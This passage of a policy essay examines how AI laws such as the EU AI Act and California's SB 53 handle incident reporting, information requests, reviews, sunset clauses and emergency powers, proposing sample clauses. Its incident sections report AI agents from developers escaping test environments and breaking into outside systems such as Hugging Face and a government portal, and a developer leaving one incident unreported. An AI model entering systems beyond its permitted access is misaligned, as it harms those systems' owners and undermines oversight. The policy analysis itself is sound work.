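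Developers choose most of the tests behind these reports, and they have commercial reasons to prefer flattering settings. A state evaluation institute can run the same test with the same tools on every company's models, so its results are comparable. The European Commission, unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, has a legal power to evaluate models. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments for the most advanced ones. A shortage of staff may limit its evaluations more than a lack of test environments. Forty of the 140 employees in the Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise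 general-purpose models alone by 2030.

A government institute may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, for instance about a model that its own government has just bought. The AI Act partly guards against this. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but the article doesn't require it to do so or to explain a refusal. The 90-day limit in the previous section's sample clause would make such an alert harder to ignore.

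The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts only in June 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Most work in academia and serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The meeting shows that the panel can take up a problem within months of its appointment, although the meeting was not an alert.

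### The first information requests

For the first year of the duties on general-purpose models, the European Commission could ask developers for information but could not require it. The Commission describes receiving information and holding technical talks with developers during that time. Its power to demand answers began on 2 August 2026, and it first used the power three weeks later. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported them by the 26th.

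Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, including how developers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how developers monitor them after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set covered compliance with the copyright and transparency duties, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the informal talks.

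The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and few recipients would guess that "simple" has a legal meaning. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI *system*, although it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. For *models*, Mondaq describes fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring a request. A developer with both a model and a chatbot might need a lawyer to find out whether it had to reply. A drafter can avoid this by requiring every request to state at the start whether the recipient must answer.

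As of October, the requests had not led the Commission to establish a breach or impose a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent both companies formal requests. Constantin's publication had not independently verified this.

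If the replies are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw the model. It has not yet publicly used any of these stronger powers, so although the requests are evidence that it is willing to ask, they don't yet show that it can get a developer to change anything.

### The incidents of 2026

The summer's incidents show how much reporting depends on who looks for trouble. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that began on 9 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases, which it could not have reported without that search, in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems.

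Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before they became public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, at the software registry RubyGems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and had apparently looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that the company couldn't confirm the rest. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly. This seems plausible, and the definition allows that reading.

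On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal in Australia. The company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the day in August, the company took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 to report it. The next table applies the usual deadlines to these dates.

| Deadline | Report due if the clock starts at the event | Report of 10 September on time only if the company learned on or after |
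|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 21 June | 7 September |
| 5 days | 23 June | 5 September |
| 10 days | 28 June | 31 August |
| 15 days | 3 July | 26 August |

If the clock starts at the event, the company missed every deadline weeks before it knew about the incident. Such a rule punishes even a careful developer for not reporting an incident it could not have noticed in time. If the clock starts at awareness, the report was certainly late under a 72-hour or five-day deadline. Under a 15-day deadline, it was on time if the company found out in the last six days of August. However, starting the clock at awareness also means that a developer that never checks its records would never be late.

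The clock hardly mattered, because none of the laws in the table clearly required this report. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out most of SB 53's categories, and the AI Act requires reports to European authorities. None of these laws entitled the Australian government, whose files the agent had opened, to a report. The invented clause below fills that gap and combines the two clocks.

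> **Reporting incidents**
>
> (1) A developer must report an incident to the regulator within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has happened. The first report may be incomplete.
>
> (2) An incident includes any case where an AI system enters, or tries to enter, a computer system without the owner's permission, even if nobody is harmed and even if the developer has not released the model.
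>
> (3) The developer must tell the owner of the computer system within the same 72 hours.
>
> (4) A developer must check the records of its AI agents for incidents at least every 30 days. If a careful check would have revealed an incident, the 72 hours run from the last day allowed for that check.
>
> (5) A report is not an admission of fault.

Under this clause, the company would have had to check its records by 18 July and report by 21 July, 51 days earlier than it did. The clause also covers a loss of control that injures nobody, which SB 53 leaves out. Some disputes would remain. For example, OpenAI's duty to report the RubyGems case would depend on whether it had good reason to believe that its agents had tried to break in.

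### Tests before release

Clause (2) expressly covers unreleased models because it is unclear whether the AI Act does. Constantin and Hardwareluxx both report that lawyers and other specialists think the Act's exemption for research and testing before release applies to the summer's tests. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model's escape from a test affects the EU market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition is a poor fit for an agent that breaks out of a laboratory, since nobody intended the agent to do so.

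Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. The involvement of a model already on the market gives the Commission some basis for acting, which it would lack if an incident involved only unreleased models. Yet reporting matters more for unreleased models, because they are often more capable and outsiders know less about them. Arnold and Llerena conclude that developers need stronger duties to share information.

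The argument for the exemption is that researchers should be able to try things without filling in forms. Clause (2) allows this by exempting everything inside the laboratory and ending the exemption once a test reaches somebody else's computer. A developer would then not have to report a model that breaks out of its sandbox but reaches only the developer's own network. That seems acceptable for incidents without an outside victim, though a law that covers only the few largest developers could reasonably require those reports too.

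### Machine-readable reports

A report is machine-readable if a computer can sort and count its contents, usually because the person reporting fills in fixed fields instead of writing a letter. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* found machine-readable reporting in only two of the eight EU digital laws it examined, and the AI Act was not one of them. About three-quarters of the laws require collecting some data on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Schrepel wants similar streams of data from the developers of the most capable models. He objects that even a 72-hour deadline gives a company enough time to release a model worldwide.

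Fixed fields make reports comparable. If three firms each report an odd failure in the same month, and each names the underlying model in the same field, a computer can detect within seconds that the three products share a model. If the firms instead send letters in three languages to three national authorities, probably nobody will notice. Separate fields for the dates of the event, its discovery and the report would also let the regulator measure how long companies take to notice incidents. In the Australian case, that interval was longer than the delay in reporting.

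If a reporting form has only fixed fields, the regulator can miss anything the form's author didn't foresee. Every form should therefore have a free-text box and a category for incidents that fit no other, and the regulator should read reports in that category most closely. The fields should also be set in the part of the law that the regulator can change by itself.

The case for live data streams is weaker than the case for fixed fields. Streaming everything users type into an assistant would be mass surveillance, so the only data a developer could ethically send would be totals, such as the number of times its agents tried to reach blocked websites. The regulator's staff would have to watch those totals and know what an unusual one means. For an office with 40 people working on AI safety, a monthly file seems a more realistic start.

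### Small firms, over-reporting and confidentiality

A monitoring system has fixed costs, which are harder for firms with few customers to bear. The July 2026 amendment simplified documentation for small and medium-sized firms, and the voluntary template for monitoring plans should help them further. A small firm that builds on another company's model may see that its product has failed but be unable to find out why, so the law should require the model's developer to answer its questions. The AI Office has opened a channel for such firms to report developers that break the rules, along with tools for whistleblowers and complaints (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The law shouldn't exempt small firms from incident reports altogether, because a ten-person company can sell software to a thousand hospitals.

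A broad definition of an incident can produce more reports than a regulator can read. Suppose a regulator has ten reviewers who can each examine 200 reports a year. A narrow definition produces 500 reports, of which 100 reveal a danger, and the reviewers find all 100. A broad definition produces 6,000 reports, of which 180 reveal a danger. The reviewers can read only a third of them, so if they choose at random they find about 60. The regulator would need about 17 reviewers to find 100 under the broad definition. Machine-readable fields improve the chance of finding dangers, because reviewers can start with the most severe cases.

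Companies have reason to report everything if they fear fines and nothing if they fear blame. The Commission has tried to ease the fear of blame by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. The evidence so far points to under-reporting by frontier developers, since OpenAI formally reported one of at least three incidents that Euractiv lists. Over-reporting may be the bigger problem among the thousands of makers of ordinary high-risk software once their duties begin. A law can therefore reasonably define reportable incidents broadly for the handful of frontier developers and more narrowly for everyone else.

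Incident reports often describe a weakness that others could exploit, so a regulator can't publish them immediately. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and has the Office of Emergency Services publish anonymized yearly summaries. But only a handful of companies train the models the law covers, so readers will often guess which one lost control of an agent. A better rule would set a date, such as 90 days after the report, on which the regulator publishes a summary naming the company unless the regulator can give a reason for waiting. Victims should be told about the incident immediately.

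### Whether the law itself works

Laws often require reports on their own administration. The AI Act requires yearly reports on police use of real-time biometric identification and on sandboxes, the Act's term for supervised trials of new products. Its reviews must also consider how many firms have entered the market and how many of them are small. These figures are useful, but they don't show whether the Act prevents harm.

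Reports cover only products that exist. If a start-up abandons software for tenants because it can't afford the conformity assessment, it files nothing, so the loss doesn't appear in the regulator's statistics. Harm that the law prevented doesn't appear either, since an applicant whom unbiased software treated fairly doesn't write in to mention it. The regulator therefore can't use its files to refute critics who exaggerate the lost innovation or defenders who exaggerate the avoided harm.

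A regulator can gather some evidence of what a law has deterred or delayed. It can record which products companies sell elsewhere but withhold from its market or release there months later. It can survey firms confidentially about which projects they dropped and why, though firms that dislike the law have a reason to exaggerate. It can also check whether companies cluster just below a threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, and twelve developers stop at 9 × 10^25 while only one stops at 1.1 × 10^26, the law has clearly changed what developers build, though that alone doesn't show whether the change was good.

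The most useful comparison is between the periods before and after a duty begins, but legislators can easily lose the chance to make it. The AI Act's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems will in practice start at the same time as the duties meant to prevent those incidents. A rise in reported incidents in 2028 might then mean that the systems had become worse, or only that reporting had begun. The postponement to December 2027 gives the EU time to collect a year of earlier figures from volunteers, if the Commission starts soon.

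### The minimum data for a review

A regulator with few staff cannot collect everything. The items below are probably the minimum a reviewer needs to judge whether a law still fits the technology.

| Data | Who supplies it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| For each incident, the dates of the event, its discovery and the report, the model involved, and whether the developer had released it | Developers and makers | Each time |
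| Attempts and escapes that caused no harm | Frontier developers | Each time |
| Results of the same dangerous-ability tests on every leading model, with the tools, the settings and the compute used for training | State institute or approved testers | Each new model, and every three months for internal ones |
| Number of models and companies just above and just below each threshold | Regulator | Yearly |
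| Decisions that AI systems made about people, with the number that somebody challenged and reversed | Employers, banks and public bodies | Yearly |
| Cost of compliance, by size of firm | Sample survey | Every two years |
| Products that firms dropped, delayed or sold only elsewhere | Sample survey and comparison with other markets | Every two years |
| The regulator's requests, the time companies took to answer, and what the regulator then did | Regulator | Yearly |

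Data collection should begin at least a year before the duties take effect, even if only from a sample of firms. The regulator should publish the figures in the same format each year so that people who distrust its conclusions can check them.

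## Review dates, expiry dates and emergency changes

A regulator can collect all of this data every year and still change nothing, so the drafter also has to state who must act on it and by when. Four kinds of clause do this, and they differ most in what happens if the responsible body does nothing. The wording in the table is invented.

| Clause | Sample wording | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to review | "The regulator shall assess the list of high-risk uses by 1 March each year and publish its findings." | The list stays as it is, and nobody knows whether it still fits |
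| Duty to propose | "Within 60 days of an assessment, the regulator shall propose a change or publish its reasons for proposing none." | The list stays as it is |
| Automatic expiry | "Part 3 expires on 31 December 2031 unless the legislature renews it." | The protection ends |
| Emergency power | "If an AI system is about to endanger lives, the regulator may order its developer to suspend it for up to 30 days." | The danger continues |

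### "May", "shall" and "shall, if necessary"

A law saying the regulator "shall review the list by 1 March" creates a duty that a court can enforce, though slowly, while "may review the list" only gives a permission the regulator probably had anyway. When Sweden sued the European Commission for missing a deadline on chemicals, the judgment came two years after the deadline.

A duty to review a law doesn't oblige anyone to change it. Article 112 of the EU AI Act, *Evaluation and Review*, therefore adds that the Commission "shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals" to amend the Act, taking into account developments in technology and the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights. Schrepel's essay, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, states that the Commission only "may" propose changes on these grounds and calls the difference between "may" and "shall" decisive.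 He has the verb wrong, but his complaint is still mostly right, because the Commission decides what is necessary. If it finds that companion chatbots harm some teenagers but believes that consumer law is enough, it can lawfully do nothing under either wording, and a court would hesitate to overrule its judgement. The two verbs lead to different results only if the Commission concludes that an amendment is necessary and then fails to propose one.

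A duty to propose a change or explain why none is needed is stronger, because saying nothing would breach it. In the longer version of his study, Schrepel wants every review to end with either a specific change or a reasoned case for keeping the law as it is.

Article 112 sets these dates:

| Subject of the review | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, and uses on the high-risk list | Every year |
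| Areas of the high-risk list, transparency duties, supervision | 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| Powers and resources of the AI Office | 2 August 2028 |
| Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that aren't high-risk | 2 August 2028, then every three years |
| The Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency | 2 August 2029, then every four years |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2031 |

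The table has no separate row for the duties on general-purpose models, the fastest-changing part of the technology, and the review of those duties is one of the slowest. The Commission must update the compute threshold "when necessary", but the first dated review that clearly covers the rest of the duties is due in August 2029, four years after they began to apply.

The yearly reviews last only until the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts ends, so the Parliament or the Council could stop them by refusing to extend that power. This would end the yearly review of the prohibitions, even though the Commission can't use the power to change them.

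### The first yearly review

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the first yearly review was due in August 2025. The European Commission adopted it on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

The Act had a test for adding high-risk uses but none for adding prohibitions, so the Commission's AI Office first wrote one with two conditions. An AI practice had to undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that the existing prohibitions didn't cover, and there had to be no other EU law that covered it. The AI Office then collected evidence from governments, the public and a database of incidents.

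The European Commission consulted the member states through meetings of the AI Board in May and June 2025. Most of the governments present saw no need to change the AI Act's prohibitions, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many said the same about the high-risk list, seven of them in writing. Their main reason was lack of experience with the rules. The prohibitions had applied for about three months, nobody could yet enforce them, and the high-risk duties were still more than a year away.

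A few governments raised specific concerns, and one asked whether chatbots that offer emotional support should be high-risk. The Commission replied that the strictest existing laws already cover some of them, as medical devices or manipulative systems, but that most of the others don't match any use on the high-risk list. It promised to monitor them. Another suggestion was to ban AI intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing cybersecurity law covered this well enough. Such a ban probably wouldn't have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face a year later, since nobody had built the AI agents involved to attack outsiders.

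A public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025 drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Just over 10% of respondents wanted more prohibitions, and about 20% wanted to add or extend high-risk uses or areas. They mentioned tenant-screening software, debt collection, companion chatbots and emotion recognition in migration control. The Commission described a "significant number" as satisfied with the existing prohibitions. But it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied, so the consultation can't show how many respondents approved of the lists.

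The AI Office used a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for evidence of harm. The database uses AI to collect incident reports, mostly from the news media. It held 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU law, such as data protection or copyright. About 10% involved products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission set aside others because they were hypothetical or because the Act's transparency duties would address them.

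Around 30% of the incidents, roughly 1,100, were left for closer study. About two-thirds resembled prohibited practices, and the rest fell within the areas of the high-risk list. Many in the first group concerned AI that makes sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. The Act prohibited some AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, but the Commission concluded that these bans didn't apply because the image-making software doesn't manipulate its victims into harmful behaviour. Many in the second group concerned political disinformation, which fits the area "justice and democratic processes" but doesn't clearly match any listed use.

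The Commission admitted that the database is incomplete and partly unverified, that it covers incidents worldwide, and that its summaries were often too short to classify an incident. A news-based database is also biased towards incidents that make headlines, such as a faked nude of a celebrity, over those the victim may never discover, such as CV-sorting software wrongly rejecting an applicant.

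The final report noted one "potential regulatory gap" for further analysis: sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. It put everything else under monitoring and recommended no change to either list. The next assessment was due in 2026.

The governments reasonably argued that they couldn't judge duties that didn't yet apply. But reviewers can also check whether AI has started to do something the drafters overlooked, which doesn't require any experience of enforcement. The images were an example, and the evidence for them was complete by the end of May 2025. A law could require yearly reviews of what AI does, starting the day it is passed, and separate reviews of how well its duties work, starting a year or two after they take effect.

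### The Digital Omnibus on AI

While the review was overdue, the Commission proposed amending the Act by ordinary legislation. Its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became the amending regulation of July 2026. An omnibus is a law that makes many small changes at once. The Commission presented it as a way to boost Europe's competitiveness (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). The final text also cites late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities, which had made compliance more expensive than expected.

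The amendment postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Providers already selling text, image or sound generators got four more months to mark their output.

Moving a start date also changes who is covered. Systems on the market before the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, and under the amendment's recitals, having one unit on the market is enough to exempt a design. If a company sells a single copy of its CV-sorting software in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The sixteen-month delay gives companies time to bring many more designs under this exemption. The exemption also gives them a reason not to improve old designs, which seems a poor incentive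 for software that may be biased. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The amendment weakened another duty that already applied. Firms previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level.

The same law added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The Act usually relies on a system's intended purpose, but these prohibitions also apply to some systems that aren't meant to produce such material. A provider breaks the law if its system's design or abilities make that result "reasonably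 foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material.

This model suits general systems better than a list of purposes. The maker of a general image generator can't avoid the rule by leaving nudity out of its marketing, but it doesn't have to remove the ability to draw human bodies. The standard for a reasonable safeguard will also rise as the technology improves, so the clause can stay the same. A drafter could use the same wording for other dangerous abilities, such as helping to write malware. The disadvantage, as usual with general standards, is that a small developer can't be sure its filters are good enough.

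### Which route changed the law

The Commission's November 2025 proposal didn't contain these prohibitions. Pressure for them grew in January 2026, when Grok, the AI assistant of the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale. According to Eunews, the Parliament announced in the middle of the month that it would push for a ban.

| Date | The yearly review | The amendment |
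|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | The Commission gathers most of its evidence | |
| August 2025 | The report is due | |
| November 2025 | | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| January 2026 | | After the Grok scandal, the Parliament announces its push for a ban |
| March 2026 | The Commission confirms that existing bans don't cover sexual deepfakes | The Council and the Parliament add a ban to their positions |
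| 7 May 2026 | | The Parliament and the Council reach a deal |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission adopts the report, which notes a "potential" gap | |
| 27 July 2026 | | The amendment enters into force |

The formal report therefore came thirteen days after the negotiators had agreed to close the gap it described. The review may still have had some influence before then. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported on 11 March that the Commission had written to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, about the late review and told him that existing bans didn't cover sexual deepfakes. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* credits this letter with giving the amendment its political impetus. But the same article reports that the Council decided on 10 March to add the ban, a day before the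 Commission's view became public. France and Spain had championed the ban, and Germany and Slovakia had joined them in threatening to block the whole amendment without it.

Several politicians claimed credit afterwards. Greens/EFA's *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU* attributes the clause to that party's initiative. Whoever proposed it first, a scandal and governments with blocking votes seem to have mattered much more than Article 112. Support was broad once the ban was in the text. In March the Parliament backed its version by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. It passed the final law in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, as The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools* reported.

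The episode also depended on luck. When the scandal broke, a bill to amend the Act was already before the Parliament and the Council, so they only had to add a clause. If it had broken in September 2026, they would have had to wait for the Commission to propose a new law. Lawmakers had similar luck with the timing of ChatGPT. A review clause should make such luck unnecessary, and here it could have. If the Commission had finished its report on time, it would have known about the gap three months before it proposed the Omnibus.

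### Schrepel's audit of eight EU laws

Like the AI Act, other EU digital laws have weak review. Schrepel compared eight of these laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production. His fourteen criteria cover how regulators gather information, what starts a change, how the change happens and who learns from it.

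He found that under all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision. Reviews usually come every three to five years, and the first one under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, isn't due until 2030. Only the Chips Act and the AI Act define indicators for judging whether they work. The Chips Act's indicators include the number of small firms taking part and the amount of venture capital that start-ups receive.

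The essay *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* differs in places from the longer version of the study. The essay counts two laws that require machine-readable reports, while the longer version treats only the Digital Services Act as a real example. The essay calls the AI Act's yearly and four-yearly reviews "glacial" and dismisses the grounds for revision in Article 112 as optional. The longer version counts both as strengths and describes the review timetable as arguably unprecedented in EU digital law. The longer version's reading fits the text of the Act, but the essay better describes what happened in the first review.

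Schrepel proposes four design principles:

1. A law should separate the parts that rarely change from the parts that a regulator can update quickly.
2. Regulators should receive a steady flow of usable data.
3. Several bodies should be able to start a review, and measurable conditions should start some reviews automatically.
4. Each law should have a body that records what worked and what failed, and another body should compare lessons across laws.

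The fourth principle, unlike the other three, deals with how changing one law affects others. For example, if changes to the Digital Services Act move a chatbot's duties from one regulator to another, somebody should check whether the AI Act still fits. He suggests a coordinating board that would publish a joint assessment every three years but have no power to make rules.

The audit measures what the laws contain. It doesn't show that laws with more of these features adapt better, and the AI Act is a reason to doubt that they do. The Act has yearly reviews, indicators and three new advisory or supervisory bodies, yet its one substantive update on prohibitions so far came through ordinary legislation after a scandal. Schrepel would reply that the weak point was the Commission's monopoly on starting changes. That is plausible, though in this case the governments found another way to force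 the change.

### Whether reviews and sunset clauses work

A 2018 report by the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission managed its full evaluations of EU laws well on the whole. Its other reviews were weaker, partly because review clauses often left unclear what the Commission had to produce and when. A clause that says only "The Commission shall review this Article" can lead to a two-page note or a two-year study. If the clause also specifies the questions, the evidence and the form of the result, a court or parliament can check whether the review meets those requirements.

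A sunset clause is meant to solve the problem of ignored reviews, because a law that nobody examines expires. Dickinson and Frazier argue that it shifts the burden of proof to a law's supporters, so a requirement to document or audit AI models would lapse unless they could show that it reduced risk. They want the statute to settle in advance who reviews it, which measurements count and which findings lead to repeal, because otherwise a review becomes "bureaucratic pageantry". They also doubt that American legislators will do this work, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision. That doubt also counts against sunset clauses, because legislators who won't make time to revise a law may not make time to renew a good one.

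American states have tried sunset laws, mostly for government agencies. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and about three dozen states followed within a few years. By 1990 around a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs, because reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system. A commission with permanent staff examines each agency, normally every twelve years, and the legislature has abolished several dozen. The permanent staff probably explain some of that success. The comparison with AI is loose, because it is easier to judge whether a board is still needed than whether a duty to test models is.

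Expiry dates also give bargaining power to people with unrelated goals. In Texas in 2017, a dispute over a bill on public toilets held up the routine renewal of several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, and the governor had to call a special session.

In other cases protection has lapsed. A federal programme that required American chemical plants to guard dangerous materials against terrorists expired on 28 July 2023. Days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but an objection in the Senate prevented a quick vote.

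A sunset clause can do more harm than good if it ends useful duties by accident. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a duty is outdated when it expires, that keeping an outdated duty does 10 units of harm, and that the legislature would repeal one outdated duty in five even without a sunset clause. If the clause removes every outdated duty, it prevents 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 units of harm on average. But there is a 70% chance that the duty is still useful, and a probability *d* that deadlock then ends it by accident. If losing a useful duty does 30 units of harm, the expected harm from accidental lapses is 0.7 × 30 × *d* = 21*d*. With these numbers, the clause is worth having only if *d* is below about 11%.

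| Cost of losing a useful duty | Highest chance of deadlock at which a sunset clause pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 34% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |

Expiry dates work well for reporting forms, detailed checklists and temporary thresholds, where a lapse does little damage, but much less well for safety duties on the most capable models. Drafters can limit the damage from a lapse by letting only the details expire. If a list of required tests expired, for example, the general duty to take reasonable care would still apply even before the legislature approved a new list.

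### How often to review a law on AI

Time horizons and training efficiency give a rough idea of how fast a review goes out of date. The next table assumes that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a pace used earlier for METR's measurements, and that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Age of the evidence | Task length compared with when the evidence was collected | Compute needed for the same ability |
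|---|---|---|
| 90 days, after an event | 1.7 times | 76% |
| 1 year | 8 times | 33% |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11% |
| 4 years | 4,096 times | 1.2% |

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubled every four months, it would grow 4,096-fold in four years. This isn't a forecast, since few trends last that long at one speed. But even if the doubling time were eight months, models would handle tasks 64 times as long after four years. Reviewing a law every four years is often enough to reconsider who should enforce it, but not to keep a list of dangerous abilities up to date.

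A yearly review does better only if its evidence is recent, and one that takes a year to write covers the previous generation of models. The first review under the AI Act took 53 weeks from the first meeting with governments to the final report. Its incident data ended in May 2025, more than two months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The Commission adopted the report less than four months before GPT-6 Astra came out.

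The yearly review under California's SB 53 is much narrower. It covers only three definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and the first review is due by 1 January 2027. One department can probably do that in a few months, but SB 53 doesn't require the legislature to vote on the department's recommendations. A normal bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, so even if everything went smoothly, a recommendation to lower the compute threshold would take a year to become law.

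An event-based review starts in response to something such as a serious incident or a request from scientists. It is the quickest of the three, but it misses gradual changes. Companion chatbots, for example, have spread among teenagers without any single event that would have started a review. Events also draw attention to harms that are easy to see. The Grok images led to a ban within months, while the harm to tenants turned away by screening software is still being monitored. A law therefore needs both scheduled and event-based reviews. Schrepel's timetable has reviews every year for technical lists, every three years for operational duties and every five years for the core of the law, with extra reviews after emergencies.

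### Emergency powers

A 90-day review is too slow if a model is attacking hospitals today. An emergency power lets a regulator act first and justify its decision afterwards. The regulator can use it to act against a product, for example by ordering a model's suspension, or to change the law itself, for example by placing a temporary new duty on every developer.

The AI Act includes some powers to tighten control, such as the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. It also loosens the rules in urgent cases. An authority can allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. A hospital might need such permission during an epidemic.

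The Act has no real fast procedure for changing the law. Under the European Union's amended text, a delegated act can take effect before the usual three-month wait ends only if the Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission that they won't object. Some other EU laws let an urgent delegated act apply immediately, with any objection coming afterwards. That procedure would suit lowering a compute threshold that has suddenly become too high. It would be much riskier for adding whole categories of regulated uses, because firms might have to withdraw products at once.

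Governments tend to keep emergency powers longer than they planned. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times and ended it two years later, after moving several of its measures into ordinary law. An AI regulator might similarly prolong a suspension order to keep an unpopular company off the market. Suspending a widely used model can also cause harm. If a clinic relies on an AI assistant to check prescriptions, switching it off may endanger patients, so the regulator should be able to disable a single function without suspending the whole model.

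The following clause limits such a power.

> **Urgent orders** (1) If the regulator has good reason to believe that an AI system is about to cause deaths or serious damage to essential services, it may order the developer to stop or limit the system's use for up to 30 days. (2) The order must describe the danger and restrict no more than is needed to prevent it. (3) If the developer objects, a court must decide within seven days whether the order stands. The order applies in the meantime. (4) The regulator may renew an order once. Any further renewal needs the legislature's approval. (5) Within 60 days after an order ends, the regulator must propose a permanent change to this Act or publish its reasons for proposing none.

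The seven days in clause (3) may not give a judge enough time to understand the evidence, but a small developer could go out of business if its only product stayed off the market for months. Clause (5) prevents the regulator from issuing successive orders for the same danger.

### A sample review clause

The next clause combines fixed dates with events and turns each review into a decision.

> **Keeping this Act up to date**
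>
> (1) By 1 March each year, the regulator must publish an assessment of every list and number in this Act. Its main evidence must be less than six months old.
>
> (2) The regulator must also publish an assessment within 90 days if the scientific panel asks for one, or if an incident reveals a danger that this Act does not address.
>
> (3) Within 60 days of an assessment, the regulator must make or propose a change, or publish its reasons for not doing so. The legislature must vote on a proposal within 90 days.
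>
> (4) If an assessment is late, the scientific panel may publish its own, and clause (3) applies to it.
>
> (5) Reporting forms expire after four years unless the regulator renews them. No other duty expires automatically.

A legislature can usually set aside its own promise to vote, so clause (3) works mainly by making a delay embarrassing. Clause (4) deals with a late regulator without requiring a lawsuit. The panel needs a budget and staff for this, since part-time scientists can't analyse thousands of incidents without help.

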